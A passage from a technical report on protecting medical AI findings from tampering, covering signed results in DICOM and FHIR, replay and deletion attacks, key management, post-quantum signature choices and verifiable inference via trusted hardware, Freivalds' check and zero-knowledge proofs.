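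The requirements could also change before they apply. The same regulation allows the European Commission to limit Article 15 and other requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and requires it to specify those cases by 2 August 2027. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the Commission has also proposed revising device law, which would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. For now, manufacturers have to follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires them to specify the IT security measures their software needs, including protection against unauthorised access.

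## Signing each result so that changes show

A digital signature stays with a result from the AI server to the clinician's viewer, so it can reveal a change that TLS does not detect, such as one made inside an interface engine. How much it helps depends on which data the server signs and what the viewer does when the signature check fails.

### What the server signs

If the AI server signed only the word "negative", an attacker could copy the word and its signature to any patient's record. The server should therefore sign a message *m* that ties the result to one patient, one image and one moment. The values in this example are invented.

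| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Patient number | 48213 |
| Study number | 7701 |
| Hash of the X-ray | 9f3a… |
| Model version | 2.4 |
| Label | Pneumothorax: positive |
| Score and threshold | 0.91 and 0.50 |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Sequence number | 5118 |

Including the threshold in the signed message can expose a changed setting. If someone raised the threshold to 0.95, the server would sign "negative" for this patient, but the viewer could compare the 0.95 in the message with the 0.50 that the hospital approved.

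The hash has to come from the original X-ray, because the viewer doesn't have the cropped and rescaled version that the model received. It should also cover the pixel values rather than the file, so that lossless recompression in the archive doesn't change it.

The result then travels as follows:

1. The server writes the fields in a fixed order and format. If it wrote 0.91 and the viewer later wrote 0.910, the two would compute different hashes.
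2. The server computes the hash of the message, *H(m)*, and uses its private key to turn the hash into a signature *s*.
3. The archive stores *m* and *s* together.
4. The viewer computes *H(m)* from the message it received and checks *s* with the server's public key.
5. The viewer compares the patient number, study number and image hash with the examination on the screen. If everything matches, it displays the result.

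DICOM signatures use a method called RSA. The server's public key is a pair of numbers, *N* and *e*, and its private key is a third number, *d*. *N* is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. The server chooses *d* so that *e* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). It signs by computing

*s* = *H(m)*^*d* mod *N*

and the viewer checks that

*s*^*e* mod *N* = *H(m)*

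Small numbers make the calculation possible by hand. If *p* is 3 and *q* is 11, then *N* is 33, and *e* = 3 and *d* = 7 fit the rule because their product, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. For a hash of 9, the server computes 9^7 mod 33 = 15 and sends this as the signature. The viewer computes 15^3 = 3,375, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 33. This matches the hash, so the check succeeds. If an attacker changes the label and the hash becomes 20, the signature still yields 9 and the check fails.

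Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out *d*. A real *N* of 3,072 bits has about 925 digits, and no published method can factor it in a practical amount of time. Real systems also pad the hash before signing it.

### Five attempts to pass off a false result

An attacker between the server and the viewer might reverse the label, move the result to another patient, replay an old result, delete the result or strip its signature. A signature check by itself detects only the reversed label.

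| Attempt | Signature check | What reveals the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the label | Fails | The signature |
| Move the result to another patient | Succeeds | The patient number |
| Replay a result from an older X-ray | Succeeds | The study number and the image hash |
| Replay an earlier result for the same X-ray | Succeeds | The sequence number, if the viewer knows the latest one |
| Delete the result | Nothing to check | A gap in the sequence numbers |
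| Strip the signature and change the label | Nothing to check | A rule against displaying unsigned results |

Changing "positive" to "negative" changes the hash, and the attacker can't compute a matching signature without the private key. Lowering the score to fit the new label doesn't help, because the signature covers the score too.

The attacker moves the result by copying the whole signed message from patient 48213's record to patient 50977's. The signature is still valid, so the viewer has to check that the patient number in the message matches the one in the open record. If the attacker changes the number to match, the signature is no longer valid.

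Suppose patient 48213 also had a normal X-ray in June, and the attacker replays its signed "negative" in place of December's "positive". The signature is valid and the patient number matches, but the study number and image hash belong to the June X-ray, so the viewer can detect the replay. A replay is harder to detect if the server analysed the December X-ray twice, perhaps first with version 2.3 of the model, which missed the pneumothorax, and then with version 2.4, which found it. Both results match the patient, the study and the image, so the viewer can reject the earlier one only if it can look up the latest sequence number for that study somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

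If result 5118 is deleted, the sequence has a gap between 5117 and 5119. A viewer that shows one patient at a time doesn't show this gap, so a separate program has to collect the numbers of all results. That program can't detect the loss of the newest result until another arrives, unless the server regularly sends a signed message with the last number it issued. The server should also send a signed result for every negative X-ray, because otherwise a deleted positive result would look the same as a negative X-ray.

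If a viewer still displays unsigned results, an attacker can alter a result and remove its signature. The attacker doesn't need to forge a new one, because the viewer checks only signed results. Such a viewer will detect accidental damage to signed results but offers little protection against deliberate changes. A warning label beside unsigned results would help only slightly if many genuine results came from older products that cannot sign, because clinicians would see the warning every day and get used to it.

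During the changeover to signing, the hospital can keep a list of the servers that sign their results, and block any unsigned result that names one of them as its source. An attacker could then name an older product that doesn't sign. To prevent that, the list should also record which findings each older product is allowed to report, and the hospital should set a date after which it accepts no unsigned AI results.

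### Signatures compared with shared-key codes

A message authentication code would reveal the same changes to *m* as a signature, but any viewer that holds the shared key could also forge results that the other viewers would accept. A hospital with 300 viewers could give each its own key, but the server would then have to attach 300 codes to every result or need advance information about where a clinician will open it.

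If there is a dispute over whether a radiologist ignored a positive finding, a message authentication code also can't show that the finding came from the server rather than the viewer.

Shared-key codes are short and fast to compute, so they are reasonable for a single link, such as the one between an old device and the router that encrypts its traffic. Readers of the DICOM standard may mistakenly think its signatures use a shared key, because the standard calls the hash inside a signature a "MAC", the usual abbreviation for a message authentication code. A change proposal, DICOM (2025), is meant to clarify the wording.

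### What DICOM signatures cover

DICOM (2026) has a signature profile for structured reports that sets out the minimum a signature must cover. That minimum matches most, but not all, of the worked example.

| Field in the example | Covered by the DICOM minimum |
|---|---|
| Patient number | No |
| Study number | Yes |
| Hash of the X-ray | Yes, under a related profile |
| Model version | Yes, if the report includes it |
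| Label, score and threshold | Yes, if they are in the report's content |
| Time | Yes, the time of the observation |
| Sequence number | No |

The missing patient number matters if a viewer takes the patient's name from the report. An attacker could change the name and number in a signed report without invalidating the signature. The study number gives some protection because it belongs to one examination of one patient, and the viewer can use it to look up the patient. DICOM may have left patient details out because hospitals have to correct misspelled names and merge duplicate records, and each correction would invalidate a signature that covered those details. A manufacturer can sign more than the minimum, and should include the patient number and have the server sign a new result after a correction.

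A signature need not cover the report's unique identifier until a person has verified the report. An attacker can therefore give an unverified AI finding a new identifier without invalidating its signature, which makes replays easier.

A related DICOM profile requires a signed report to include a hash or signature for every image it lists as evidence. The report's signature covers that list, so a viewer can detect a finding attached to the wrong scan. Manufacturers that claim conformance to this profile must also state when their product does and does not sign reports.

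Other profiles cover images. One is for the machine that created the image. Another, in DICOM, is for a technician or physician who approves the image and proves their identity with a login or smart card.

DICOM is less strict about checking signatures. One of its profiles requires systems that receive signed objects to validate signatures "wherever possible", and in some cases to remove them before sending an object on. The viewer might then receive the archive's signature instead of the AI server's, and would have to trust that nobody had changed the result in the archive. For AI findings, a hospital should choose an archive that forwards every object bit for bit with its original signature.

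A DICOM signature doesn't protect the HL7 v2 message that carries the same finding to the radiology information system, so an attacker could still change the finding in that message.

### FHIR and IHE

FHIR uses two structures for this, Provenance and Signature. A Provenance resource points to another record, such as an AI finding, and records who or what produced it, when, and from which sources. It can include a Signature, which holds the signature value, the signer and the time of signing. In the worked example, the producer would be the AI server and the source would be the X-ray.

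The signature is optional, however, and Provenance is usually a separate record. Someone who deletes that record removes the signature without changing the finding, so the viewer needs the same rule against unsigned results. FHIR servers may also store a record in a different format from the one they received, or add a version number and a save time, so the signer and the viewer have to agree on a standard form of the record to hash.

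The organisation Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) specifies how products should use existing health standards together. Its Document Digital Signature profile specifies XML signatures for whole documents, such as PDF reports. IHE has drafted a version that uses JSON, a format common in web software, because customers asked for it. Another IHE profile, Audit Trail and Node Authentication, covers machine certificates and the logging of security events, but not signatures for each result.

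### Why few products sign

DICOM signatures have existed since at least 2004, when the committee clarified their use in structured reports, according to *WG-14*, DICOM's history of its security working group. Programmers can use existing toolkits instead of writing the code themselves. OFFIS's *SiStructuredReportingProfile Class Reference* documents the structured report profile in DCMTK, a free DICOM toolkit, and the commercial toolkit LEADTOOLS lists the same profile in its version 23.

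Hospitals seem to use signatures rarely, judging by remarks from Mirsky and colleagues and from Clunie. There appears to be no published count of products that sign AI findings or check the signatures. A hospital can check whether a product supports signatures before buying it by reading its conformance statement, the manufacturer's technical description of what the product can do. The DICOM template for this statement allows manufacturers to mark the signature section "N/A".

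Much of the problem is that signing helps only when AI products sign their results and viewers check the signatures. Archives also change objects for good reasons. Some compressed formats let them divide the image data into different pieces, which can invalidate a signature even though the picture is the same. DICOM also leaves each site to decide how to create, check and distribute certificates, which is another obstacle.

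The same profile also allows MD5 and SHA-1, two old hash functions for which researchers have found collisions (pairs of different messages with the same hash). Every system that checks signatures must support both. Someone who can influence a report before the server signs it could prepare two versions with the same hash, obtain a signature on the harmless one and attach it to the other. Altering a report that is already signed in the archive is much harder, because the attacker would have to match an existing hash instead of creating a matching pair from scratch. Viewers should reject new signatures that use MD5 or SHA-1.

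In March 2026, Zhang, Ge and colleagues presented the DICOM security group with a draft revision, *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*. The draft removes the old hash functions from new profiles, requires RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits and adds elliptic-curve signatures, which are much shorter than RSA ones. They also note that most certificate authorities, systems and libraries no longer support the certificate format that DICOM prescribes, which is reason enough for a manufacturer to avoid the current profile.

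According to a summary in the DICOM committee's news, products will be able to claim support for signing and for checking signatures separately. A hospital should ask for both, since signing results on the AI server is of little use if the viewer doesn't check the signatures.

### Looking after the keys

Each AI server should create its own private key and never export it. According to DICOM (2024), service or installation engineers typically set up the key and certificate that a machine uses to sign the objects it creates. If a manufacturer's engineers installed the same key at every hospital, someone who stole it from one could forge results at all of them.

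Viewers need a list of the public keys they may trust, and the hospital should manage that list centrally. An attacker who can add a key to it can sign false results that pass every check.

If someone steals a private key on 1 June and the hospital discovers this on 1 September, the hospital has to withdraw the certificate and treat the results signed in those three months as doubtful. Earlier results are in doubt too, because the thief can write any date into the time field. A timestamp from a separate service removes the doubt about earlier results. The service receives a hash of the signature, adds the current time and signs both, so the thief can't obtain a timestamp dated May. DICOM supports such timestamps but does not require them.

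Timestamps also help when certificates expire. A result signed in 2026 is still valid after the server's certificate expires in 2028. The viewer should check whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing, which requires a timestamp that the signer could not have faked. The hospital must keep the old public keys for as long as it keeps the results.

### A log that reveals changes

The sequence numbers and the comparison between the server's log and the patient record are useful only if nobody can quietly rewrite the log. A hash chain makes changes visible by computing a value for each entry from the entry itself and the value before it:

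*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ)

In a toy version, a positive result counts as 1 and a negative one as 0. The chain starts at 10, and each new value is the remainder when (7 × the previous value + the result) is divided by 97.

| Sequence number | True result | Chain value | Chain value if 5118 becomes negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5117 | Negative | 70 | 70 |
| 5118 | Positive | 6 | 5 |
| 5119 | Negative | 42 | 35 |

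Changing one result changes its own value and the value after it, so an attacker who edits only entry 5118 leaves stored values that no longer match the entries. A real log uses a strong hash function such as SHA-256 and hashes the whole signed message, so changing the patient number or time would have the same effect.

An attacker who controls the log server can recompute the whole chain and store 35 at the end. The hospital therefore has to copy the latest value to a separate system at short intervals. If that system received 42 at 11:00, the rewritten chain will not match it. The attacker can still rewrite entries made since the last copy, so copying the value once a day leaves up to a day of results exposed.

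DICOM defines audit messages that record security events and describes sending them to a log server over TLS. Once stored there, the messages still need a hash chain or similar protection.

### What a valid signature cannot guarantee

An attacker can get a valid signature on a false result by stealing the key or by controlling the serving software before it signs. Attestation addresses only the second.

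An attacker who controls the viewer can change the displayed result without forging a signature. The viewer can receive a signed "positive", skip the signature check and display "negative" with a tick beside it. A hospital that suspects this should check the stored result on a separate machine with separately installed software.

An attacker can also damage a signature. The viewer then blocks the true result, and the clinician has to read the scan without AI help. This does less harm than a false negative, but it could delay an urgent case that depends on its place in the worklist. The security team should investigate failed signature checks instead of treating them as technical faults, especially if they affect one patient or one type of finding.

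### Choosing an algorithm for a device that lasts ten years

A hospital that buys an AI server or scanner in 2026 may still be using it in 2036, and by then someone could have found a way to forge its signatures. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, would break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Post-quantum signatures rely on mathematical problems that should be hard even for such computers.

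An attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt them years later, but a method of forging signatures discovered in 2031 cannot change what a clinician read in 2026. It would still endanger every device signing with the affected algorithm, and it would let an attacker create a false result dated 2026 for use in a lawsuit or a comparison with an earlier scan. To protect old results, the hospital has to add new timestamps made with a stronger algorithm before the old one fails.

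HAWK shows the risk of adopting a new algorithm too early. This post-quantum signature method was under consideration as a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The model found a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a private key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to give the security originally promised, which removed much of its appeal.

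As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, the attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no product had to change, but a manufacturer that had built it into a scanner would have had to replace the scheme.

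Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and did not publish the methods or name the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

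Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of national security systems to speed up the same move. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. The NSA told operators to look for every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, and for the related EdDSA signatures, but didn't list RSA. It accepted 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 as temporary measures.

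That inference is plausible but not certain. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken and that none of them was approved for national security systems, so the list may partly repeat old policy. The temporary measures may also be less safe than they look. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

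DICOM's current signature profiles allow only RSA, and the March draft would add five elliptic-curve options. Three of them, P-256, Ed25519 and Ed448, are in the groups that the NSA told operators to find. Zhang and colleagues left post-quantum signatures as an open question, so manufacturers have no standard DICOM profile for them yet.

The main candidate is ML-DSA, a NIST standard based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic published papers on lattices in the same week. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind ML-DSA over the long run. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the papers don't break the standard, because the new methods need a quantum computer and have an advantage only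 for lattices far larger than those ML-DSA uses. NIST (2026) assessed the papers and remains confident in its standards.

| Algorithm | Signature size | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | 64 bytes | On the NSA's list of algorithms to find |
| RSA with 3,072 bits | 384 bytes | Temporary measure only |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | NIST standard and the usual choice for new systems |
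| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | NIST standard that depends only on hash functions |

The larger signatures add little to the size of a medical image, since an X-ray file takes up several megabytes. SLH-DSA is slow to sign, but the delay is acceptable for a classifier that returns a few hundred results a day. SLH-DSA is a sensible backup because better attacks on lattice-based schemes would not affect it.

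DICOM allows several signatures on one object, so a manufacturer could add an ML-DSA signature beside the RSA one. Existing software would check the RSA signature, while newer viewers must require both to be valid. If they accepted either, an attacker would only have to forge the weaker one. Valsorda makes a similar point about certificates, where a system is secure only after its operators have removed every vulnerable key it trusts.

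Being able to replace an algorithm matters more than picking the perfect one. Otto reports that the NSA wants operators to record which algorithms each system uses and to identify equipment they cannot update. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* reports no "immediate and widespread threat" but includes healthcare among the sectors responsible for secure services. Matishak and Martin report that the US government has until 2031 to move signatures on its most important systems to post-quantum methods. A device bought now will be halfway through its life by then.

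Before buying such a device, a hospital should ask whether the manufacturer can update the device's signature algorithm, keys and certificates through software, and how the device checks those updates. If that check relies on an algorithm that later fails, an attacker could install false serving software, and the device would sign whatever results that software produced.

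## Proving that the approved model produced the result

A valid signature shows which server issued a result, but an attacker who controls that server can make it sign a label the model never produced. To rule this out, the clinician's viewer needs evidence that the approved model computed this label from this X-ray. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) calls this property computational integrity. A hospital can get such evidence from hardware that isolates the model, from a check that repeats some of the computation, or from a mathematical proof.

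### Protected hardware

Some processors can isolate part of a computer so that even the operating system cannot read or change what runs there. The isolated part is called a trusted execution environment, or protected environment for short. Older versions protected one program in a small area of memory. Newer ones, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV, protect a whole virtual machine with up to terabytes of memory (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*), which is more than enough for a medical classifier.

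The hospital also needs to know what is running inside, and attestation supplies this. For a pneumothorax classifier it could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer publishes a hash of the approved package, which contains the model, the serving software, the threshold and the label file.
2. When the AI server starts, the processor hashes the package as it loads into the protected environment.
3. The software inside creates a new pair of signing keys, and the private key never leaves.
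4. The hospital sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the hash and the new public key, using a key that the chip maker built in.
5. The hospital checks the report's signature, the random number and the hash. If all three are right, it adds the public key to the list that its viewers trust.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report. From then on, viewers check signed results as before, but a valid signature now also shows that the key belongs to a server that loaded the approved package.

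Every step that turns the image into a label has to run inside the protected environment. If an outside program applied the threshold or looked up the label, an attacker could reverse the result there, and the attestation report would still be correct because the protected part computed the right score. The package hash also has to cover the threshold and the label file. If the software read them from an ordinary folder after starting, an attacker could change them unnoticed.

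The image needs protection on its way to the model, because the server could otherwise replace it. In *A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation* (Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues, 2024), the client sends the image directly to the protected environment over an encrypted connection that includes attestation.

Running the model in protected hardware adds little time. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, a compressed DenseNet-121, an image classifier with 8 million parameters, took 0.178 seconds longer in protected hardware than the larger DenseNet-201 took without protection.

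Graphics processors (GPUs) usually sit outside the protected environment. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out that an attacker can change a model after the main processor checks it and before it reaches the GPU. They propose checking the model on the GPU itself, but hardware attestation of that check still depends on a future link between Intel's protected machines and GPUs. Some high-end GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected mode, though Chen and colleagues consider the software for it immature.

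*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) checks signed models as they load into GPU memory, up to 269 times as fast as a check on the main processor. The speed matters less for a medical classifier. If hashing a language model with 1.6 billion parameters takes up to 26 seconds on the main processor, hashing an image classifier with 25 million should take less than half a second. Such a check shows that the server loaded the right file, but not that this file produced the result.

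Protected hardware requires trust in the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around its isolation. Chen and colleagues describe side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. These attacks mostly threaten privacy, but also integrity if they expose a key. An attacker who learned the server's signing key could sign false results on any computer, and one who extracted the chip's built-in key could make an ordinary computer pass attestation. Hospitals can limit the damage by installing processor updates promptly and refusing attestation reports from outdated versions.

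Attestation measures software only when it loads. If the approved package has a flaw like the ones in Triton, an attacker can take it over later and the hash will still match. The protected package should therefore be as small as possible, which is a reason not to put a full-featured model server inside it.

### Checking the result by computing it again

The simplest check is to run a second copy of the model on a separate machine and compare the answers. This catches any change unless the attacker controls both machines. Different hardware can round numbers differently, so the comparison has to allow for tiny differences in the score.

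A second copy of the model isn't always available or affordable. Fides, which Kumar and colleagues first described in 2023, uses a smaller model instead. The full model runs on an untrusted server, and a compressed model trained to imitate it runs in protected hardware on the same server. Both send their probabilities for every category to the client, which checks them for signs that someone has changed the full model's answer.

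The two models sometimes disagree without any attack, so simply comparing their labels would raise false alarms. Kumar and colleagues found that attacks pushed the models' probabilities apart when the models agreed, but tended to bring them closer together when the models already disagreed. No fixed limit on the difference could therefore separate attacks from ordinary results. Instead, they trained a small neural network to detect attacks, using a second network that generated increasingly convincing false results.

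In one group of tests, the attacker changed the finished probabilities directly, which matches an output integrity attack. A naive attacker changed them arbitrarily, while an advanced one tried to avoid detection. The table shows the detector's accuracy across three types of network.

| Image collection | Categories | Naive attacker | Advanced attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% to 97% | 95% to 98% |
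| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 90% to 93% | 82% to 90% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 82% to 84% | 76% to 79% |

The detector's average accuracy across all image collections and attacks, including altered inputs and models, was 91.15%. That is too low for a hospital. If its error rate on genuine results matched its overall error rate, a department that takes 200 X-rays a day would get about 18 false alarms daily. Kumar and colleagues used no medical images and did not test a yes/no classifier.

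After detecting an attack, Fides can also guess the original answer with an average accuracy of 80%, but a clinician is better off with no AI result than with that guess.

A more basic objection to Fides applies to small classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the compressed models were about as accurate as the full ones (96.91% against 96.74% for one pair). A hospital with similar results could run the compressed model in protected hardware and use its answer, without a detector. Fides makes more sense where compression reduces accuracy, as it did on ImageNet.

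### Freivalds' check

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and checking a product takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. Suppose an untrusted GPU receives matrices *A* and *B* and returns *C*, supposedly their product. Freivalds' check, from 1977, picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is correct, the two are always equal.

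Take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). An attacker changes the 12 to 15. There are four possible choices of *r*:

| *r* | *Br* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* with the false 15 | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (6, 12) | (6, 15) | Yes |
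| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (10, 22) | (10, 25) | Yes |

One round misses this error half the time, and it misses any other error at most half the time. If *C* is wrong, the difference *AB* − *C* has at least one nonzero entry. If every other entry of *r* is held fixed, switching the entry that multiplies it between 0 and 1 changes the product (*AB* − *C*)*r*, so at most one of the two values can hide the error. Twenty independent rounds miss an error with probability at most 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million.

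Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while each round of the check takes about three million. An attacker who knew *r* in advance could easily construct a false *C* that passes, so the check runs in protected hardware, which also performs the steps between the matrix multiplications. Chen and colleagues note that this arrangement works well for conventional image classifiers, whose other steps need little computation.

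### Allowing for rounding error

GPUs round their results, so even an honestly computed product rarely matches the exact value. Earlier systems converted everything to whole numbers to avoid this. Attention, the step in which a language model weighs parts of a text against each other, includes exponentials that don't produce whole numbers, so Chen and colleagues needed a different solution for it.

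They replace the zeros and ones with a random vector *w* drawn from a bell curve, and accept the product if no entry of *A*(*Bw*) − *Cw* is larger than a tolerance *ε*. To set *ε*, they run honest computations, find the largest difference and double it. If *σ* is the size of the error in the worst row of *C*, the chance of missing it in *τ* rounds is at most

(2Φ(*ε*/*σ*) − 1)^*τ*

where Φ(*x*) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With the ten rounds that Chen and colleagues used, an error ten times the tolerance slips through about once in 100 billion attempts. An error equal to the tolerance slips through up to 2% of the time, and one a tenth of that size almost always does.

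An attacker could therefore make very small changes, but these could reverse a result only for patients whose scores are almost exactly at the threshold. Chen and colleagues found that the numbers used to pick the model's next word differed by at most 0.0031 from those of ordinary inference. If the number *z* behind a classifier's score shifted by that much, a score near 0.5 would change by less than 0.001.

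Freivalds' check doesn't work for the exponentials, so Chen and colleagues use the rule that *e*^*a* × *e*^*b* = *e*^(*a*+*b*). The protected hardware raises the returned values to secret powers, multiplies them and takes one logarithm. The result has to match a sum that the hardware can compute with little computation.

They measured both checks on a language model with 14 billion parameters:

| Stage | What they checked | Check | Full recomputation in protected hardware |
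|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a 6,000-token prompt | Exponentials | 0.12 s | 2.34 s |
| Reading a 6,000-token prompt | Matrix product | 0.036 s | 0.41 s |
| Writing one token | Exponentials | 0.45 ms | 7.34 ms |
| Writing one token | Matrix product | 0.27 ms | 3.73 ms |

Each check caught all 1,000 deliberately altered results and rejected none of 1,000 unaltered ones. The alterations changed randomly chosen values by about 1% or more. An attacker who knew the tolerance would try smaller changes, so the formula is a better guide than the perfect score to how well the checks would work against attackers.

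With a 6,000-token prompt, the whole system produced its first token 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as a system running entirely in protected hardware. Chen and colleagues do not compare its speed with that of unprotected inference, so the total slowdown from the protection is unclear.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a server show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret data, such as the model's weights. Anyone can check the proof, and the method needs no protected hardware. The manufacturer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The proof then shows that the server has weights that match the commitment, and that a model with these weights turns the image *x* into the result *y*.

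According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), zkCNN, a proof system for image classifiers, should prevent a dishonest server from producing a proof that passes the check when the result differs from the committed model's prediction for that image. The proof doesn't show that the prediction is medically correct. The model's structure must be public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes, though its weights can stay secret.

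Many of these systems rely on a method called sumcheck, which verifies a huge sum without adding it up. This works for neural networks because every entry of a matrix product is a sum. Take *h*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*. Adding its values for all four combinations of 0 and 1 gives 0 + 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. The server proves this total in two rounds:

1. The server adds up over *y* only and sends the formula 7*x* + 1. The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 + 8 = 9 and accepts. It then picks a random number, say 5, for which the formula gives 36.
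2. The server sets *x* to 5 and sends 10 + 16*y*. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets 10 + 26 = 36, as it should. It picks another random number, say 2, for which the formula gives 42.

Finally, the checker computes *h*(5, 2) itself and also gets 42. A server that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false formula in round 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random number would almost certainly reveal the difference later. The four values in this example are quick to add directly, but checking a sum of a billion values takes only about 30 rounds. In practice, the server derives the random numbers from a hash of the proof so far. It can then store the finished proof with the finding, and the viewer can check it at any time.

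Checking a proof is usually quick, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the network and uses arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured 147.7 seconds to prove a language model's computation that had taken 0.095 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Their own system splits the network into parts and proves them in parallel. *ZKTorch* (2025) gives times for larger inputs.

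| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN, measured by Sanjaya and colleagues | VGG16, an image classifier | 67 seconds | 2.3 milliseconds |
| zkComposer | VGG16 | 20.6 seconds | 0.8 milliseconds |
| ZKTorch | ResNet-50, an image classifier, with a 224 × 224 image | 1 hour 45 minutes | 63 seconds |
| ZKTorch | 3D-UNet, which outlines kidneys and tumours in a 3D scan | 6.6 days | 4 hours |

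The rows aren't directly comparable, because the systems use different methods and machines (192 processor cores for the first two rows, a 64-thread server with 4 TB of memory for the others). The ResNet-50 figure is the better guide for a chest X-ray, since many classifiers take images of about the same size as ResNet-50 does.

Proof times may fall quickly. Xia and colleagues cite the company Attestable, which reports proofs for a 31-billion-parameter language model at 53 tokens per second on one GPU. If proofs for image classifiers became that fast, delay would no longer be a reason to avoid them.

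A faster alternative to a full proof provides less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all its intermediate values and then reveals only those along one path through the network. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. The method depends on statistical assumptions about how networks behave, and the server has to reveal some of the weights.

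Proof systems also round the model's numbers. ZKTorch's version of ResNet-50 classified 76.04% of test images correctly, compared with 76.46% for the reference version. The difference is small, but the proof applies to the rounded model, so the manufacturer would have to validate that version and get it approved.

A limited search found no medical trial that used proofs of inference to show which model produced a diagnosis. The closest example is *zkFL-Health* (2025), a design for hospitals that train a model together. Its proofs took 45 seconds for one network and 113 seconds for another, but they cover the step that combines the hospitals' contributions, not a prediction for a patient. *Privacy-Preserving and Trustworthy Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* (2024) mentions a proof of ownership for a model that removes bones from chest X-rays. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors,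 found that none offered proofs of inference, and rated the technique as still needing research and development.

### Comparing them on one X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital runs a pneumothorax classifier the size of ResNet-50 on 200 X-rays a day.

| Method | What the hospital has to trust | Likely delay per X-ray | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole classifier in protected hardware | The chip maker and the attested software | Under a second | Leaked keys and flaws in the approved software |
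| GPU with Freivalds' check | The same, but not the GPU | Probably under a second | Very small changes pass if the tolerance allows for rounding |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the published commitment | 1 hour 45 minutes | Too slow for the clinician |

Protected hardware is the best fit. A classifier this small can run entirely on the main processor, so Freivalds' check adds complexity for little benefit. The check becomes worthwhile for 3D scan models or large language models, which need a GPU.

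A zero-knowledge proof would come too late for most decisions. At Mardin, the CT scan followed the X-ray by a median of 73 minutes, so the scan would usually come before the proof. Proving all 200 results would also keep about 15 servers running around the clock. But the hospital could use one server to audit ten results a day. If it chose the ten at random after the results had arrived, and an attacker was reversing 5% of results, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one reversed result within six days.

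Running a clean copy of the model would check the result in seconds, so the proof is useful mainly when the manufacturer runs the classifier in its own cloud and refuses to share the weights.

With all three methods, the hospital still has to make sure that *x* is the patient's real X-ray. The evidence also has to cover the cropping and rescaling before the model runs and the threshold and labels applied to its output.

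### Whether hospitals should secure ordinary access first

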